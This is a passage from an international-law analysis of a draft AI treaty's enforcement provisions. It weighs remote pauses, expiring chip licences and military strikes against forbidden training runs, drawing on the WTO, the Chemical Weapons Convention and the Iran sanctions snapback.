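This promise should hold for a pause because State B has consented to the pause. State A has therefore committed no wrong that State B could answer with countermeasures, and State B can also give up its freedom to impose lawful sanctions. The promise is much weaker for a missile strike. It covers only actions that meet the article's requirements, and a government that has just lost a data centre is likely to decide that the strike did not meet them. The promise also cannot remove State B's right of self-defence under the Charter, which prevails over other treaties.

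The other parties also cannot promise to accept every strike. Article 41 of the Articles on State Responsibility bars states from recognising as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm. If a strike was aggression, the parties could not make it lawful by calling it a Protective Action.

### States that stay out or leave

The draft also applies Protective Actions to non-parties, but a state that has not joined has not consented to them, so the clause can only affect how the parties treat one another. Under Article I, the parties promise to assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" against superintelligence projects in non-party states. That promise might assure State A that its partners would not obstruct it, but a partner that knowingly helped with unlawful sabotage could share responsibility for it.

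The rules on withdrawal are stronger. Article XV requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must place its larger chip clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the Council, or make them permanently inoperable. The state has consented to these duties, and they bind it for the whole year, which is more than twelve times as long as the company's run. If State B gave notice and kept its chips, it would breach the agreement while still a party, and State A could take countermeasures.

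Under Article XV, a state remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves the agreement. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Council's authority came from the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. An AI agreement would not have that authority over former parties.

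Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, withdrawal ends a state's obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. The drafters could therefore partly solve the problem by stating that each party's consent to a remote pause lasts for, say, five years after it leaves. Article XV does not clearly do this, and it calls the departed state a non-party. An explicit provision could well make a pause lawful, but probably not a missile strike to which the former party objected.

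### Enforcement without force

States have already agreed to several ways of enforcing treaties without armed force. In the World Trade Organization, for example, a member can ask to suspend trade concessions to another member that has ignored a ruling. The Dispute Settlement Body approves the request unless every member, including the one that made it, agrees to refuse, so the losing member cannot block the request alone. If the losing member disputes the amount, arbitrators limit the suspension to the harm that the winning member has suffered.

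The World Trade Organization's process can take years, and permission to suspend obligations is worth little to a small economy. In 2000 the organization allowed Ecuador to suspend up to $201.6 million a year in obligations to the European Union in a dispute over bananas, but it never did. In December 2019 the Appellate Body no longer had enough members to hear appeals, so the losing side could stall a ruling by appealing it.

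**The Chemical Weapons Convention** relies on pressure from the other parties. Its Article XII lets the conference of the parties suspend a violator's rights under the treaty and recommend collective measures that comply with international law. The conference must refer particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Scher and colleagues model part of their Article XI on these provisions.

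This procedure can be slow. In April 2021 the conference suspended Syria's right to vote and hold office, partly because its air force had used chemical weapons in March 2017. Referral to the Security Council was unlikely to achieve much more, since Russia and China had vetoed sanctions on Syria over chemical weapons in February 2017. An AI agreement could copy the procedure without legal difficulty, but the company would finish its run long before the conference voted.

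**The "snapback" of UN sanctions on Iran** was a way to restore sanctions that the Security Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. A Just Security interview explains that the countries negotiating the deal wanted a mechanism that no permanent member could block. Under Resolution 2231, a participating state could report "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Crowell & Moring's *Impending Deadline for UN Action on Iran*, a law firm guide, points out that any permanent member could veto that vote, which would bring the sanctions back.

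France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution in the Security Council to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted won four of the nine votes it needed, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia (Global Issues, *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*, 2025). A week later the Council rejected a six-month delay that Russia and China supported, again with four votes in favour and nine against (Massoud, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*, 2025). The three European governments hold that the sanctions returned on 28 September.

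Russia and China say they did not. The United Nations record of the 19 September meeting shows that Russia rejected the European attempt and blamed the United States for the crisis. Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026) recounts that the United States left the deal in 2018 and that Iran began reducing its compliance almost a year later. Russia and China also argue that the Europeans skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure, and that the UN measures ended when Resolution 2231 expired in October 2025.

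The European position follows the text of the resolution more closely, since the Europeans gave notice before the resolution expired and no vote stopped the 30-day process. But the disagreement has weakened the sanctions in practice. The Council needed consensus to appoint experts to monitor them, and never reached it. In September 2026 Russia and China opposed reactivating the Council's Iran sanctions committee, according to Massoud (2026), *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*. The following week they vetoed an extension of the monitoring mandate that eleven of the fifteen members supported, according to Nichols (2026), *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*.

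An AI agreement could use the same design, but the parties could not create UN sanctions by themselves. The Security Council would have to adopt and suspend the sanctions in advance, while neither the United States nor China stood accused of a violation. It would also need to appoint the monitors in advance, so that nobody could block them later. The clock would have to be much shorter, because if State A gave notice on day 10, a 30-day clock would run until day 40, eleven days after the company had finished.

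### Chips that need permission to run

The November 2025 draft also offers a way to stop a run without breaking into anyone's network. Article VII lists "remote deactivation capabilities" among the methods the technical body may require. They would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The corresponding list in MIRI's earlier version omits them.

A state would accept these controls when it joined, so their use would rest on consent. Switching off the chips is also very unlikely to count as force if they work normally once reactivated. The two-member Council is again the weak point, because it would need the violator's agreement if the violator were the United States or China.

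In their notes on withdrawal, Scher and colleagues mention two stronger arrangements left out of the draft. With mutual killswitches, the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. This would avoid the veto, but each country could wipe out its rival's lawful computing in a crisis or by mistake. Under the other arrangement, new chips would keep running only while several countries renewed the chips' licences.

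Expiring licences are the better choice. The violator's chips would stop unless the other parties approved a renewal, so a disagreement would work against the violator, as with the Iran sanctions. The other parties would not have to do anything to a computer in State B, so State B could hardly call the result sabotage. An expiring licence could stop even a hidden cluster, if the company could not remove the lock.

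Neither arrangement is ready. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop locks able to withstand a government secretly trying to defeat them. Less secure versions might take months. They think refitting existing chips could take another one or two years, provided the parties already knew where the chips were. A company with older, undeclared chips could avoid the system completely.

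Governments may also distrust hardware that foreigners can switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote-shutdown features in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had a kill switch and warned that hackers could exploit one. An international licensing body would address part of China's concern, because no single company or government would control the licences, but it would also be a valuable target for hackers.

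### Three possible clauses

A drafter could combine these ideas in different ways. The three clauses below run from the safest in law to the most contestable.

1. **Expiring licences.** AI chips run only with a licence that lasts seven days. The technical body renews it if inspectors confirm that the chips are doing permitted work.
2. **A pause by consent.** If a panel from uninvolved countries finds within 48 hours that a run probably exceeds the cap, any party may remotely pause that run for up to 30 days. The acting party compensates the owner if the finding proves wrong.
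3. **Force on a party's own judgement.** A party with credible evidence of a forbidden run may disable or destroy the chips.

The table assumes that State A raises the alarm on day 10, that the chips in the first clause have working locks, and that State A can carry out the other two clauses immediately.

| Clause | Legal position | Latest day the run stops | Share of the planned computing used by then |
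|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licences | Consent, with no intrusion and no force | Day 17 | 58% |
| Pause by consent | Consent to an intrusion short of force | Day 12 | 41% |
| Force on a party's own judgement | Usually unlawful without an armed attack | Day 10 | 34% |

The third clause is not worth the risk. It saves two days compared with the second, but it could make the whole agreement void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm. Drafters who insist on it should put it in a separate treaty, so that the cap would survive if a court struck the clause down. Alternatively, drafters could leave force out, commit the parties to take urgent cases to the Security Council, and state that the agreement does not affect anyone's rights under the Charter.

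The second clause is the most useful for the near future because it does not depend on new chips. It would help only if some party could pause the run and the panel had enough access to reach a finding within 48 hours. Licences could do much of what this clause does as locked chips replaced older ones.

### Would such a clause invite abuse or keep states out?

A government could misuse a power to act on credible evidence. It might sabotage a rival's lawful AI industry and claim that it had feared a forbidden training run. Article XII forbids parties to use Protective Actions as a pretext for taking territory or resources or changing a regime, but does not mention commercial advantage. The victim could complain under Article XI, but only after the damage was done.

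Scher and colleagues reply that states which understand the danger will probably act against it anyway, and that explicit rules make misuse easier to prevent. MIRI adds that the draft aims to avert military conflict by giving states alternatives such as verification, dispute resolution and orderly withdrawal. These are good arguments for limiting sabotage and force, but weaker ones for authorising force. A treaty can require a state that attacks a data centre to explain itself publicly and to stop as soon as the threat ends, without declaring the attack lawful in advance.

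The clause might also discourage states from joining, because a state that joins consents to sabotage on its territory, while one that stays out keeps its full legal protection. The draft offsets this by letting parties own large AI clusters under supervision and by having them normally refuse to sell AI chips to outsiders. It also exposes outsiders to Protective Actions, so staying out would not make a state safe in practice.

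Access to chips is a more defensible incentive to join than the threat of military strikes, because a treaty that a state joined under such a threat could be void. Smaller states would have a further reason to hesitate under the November 2025 version, because they would accept sabotage on their own territory without a vote on the Council that reviews it.
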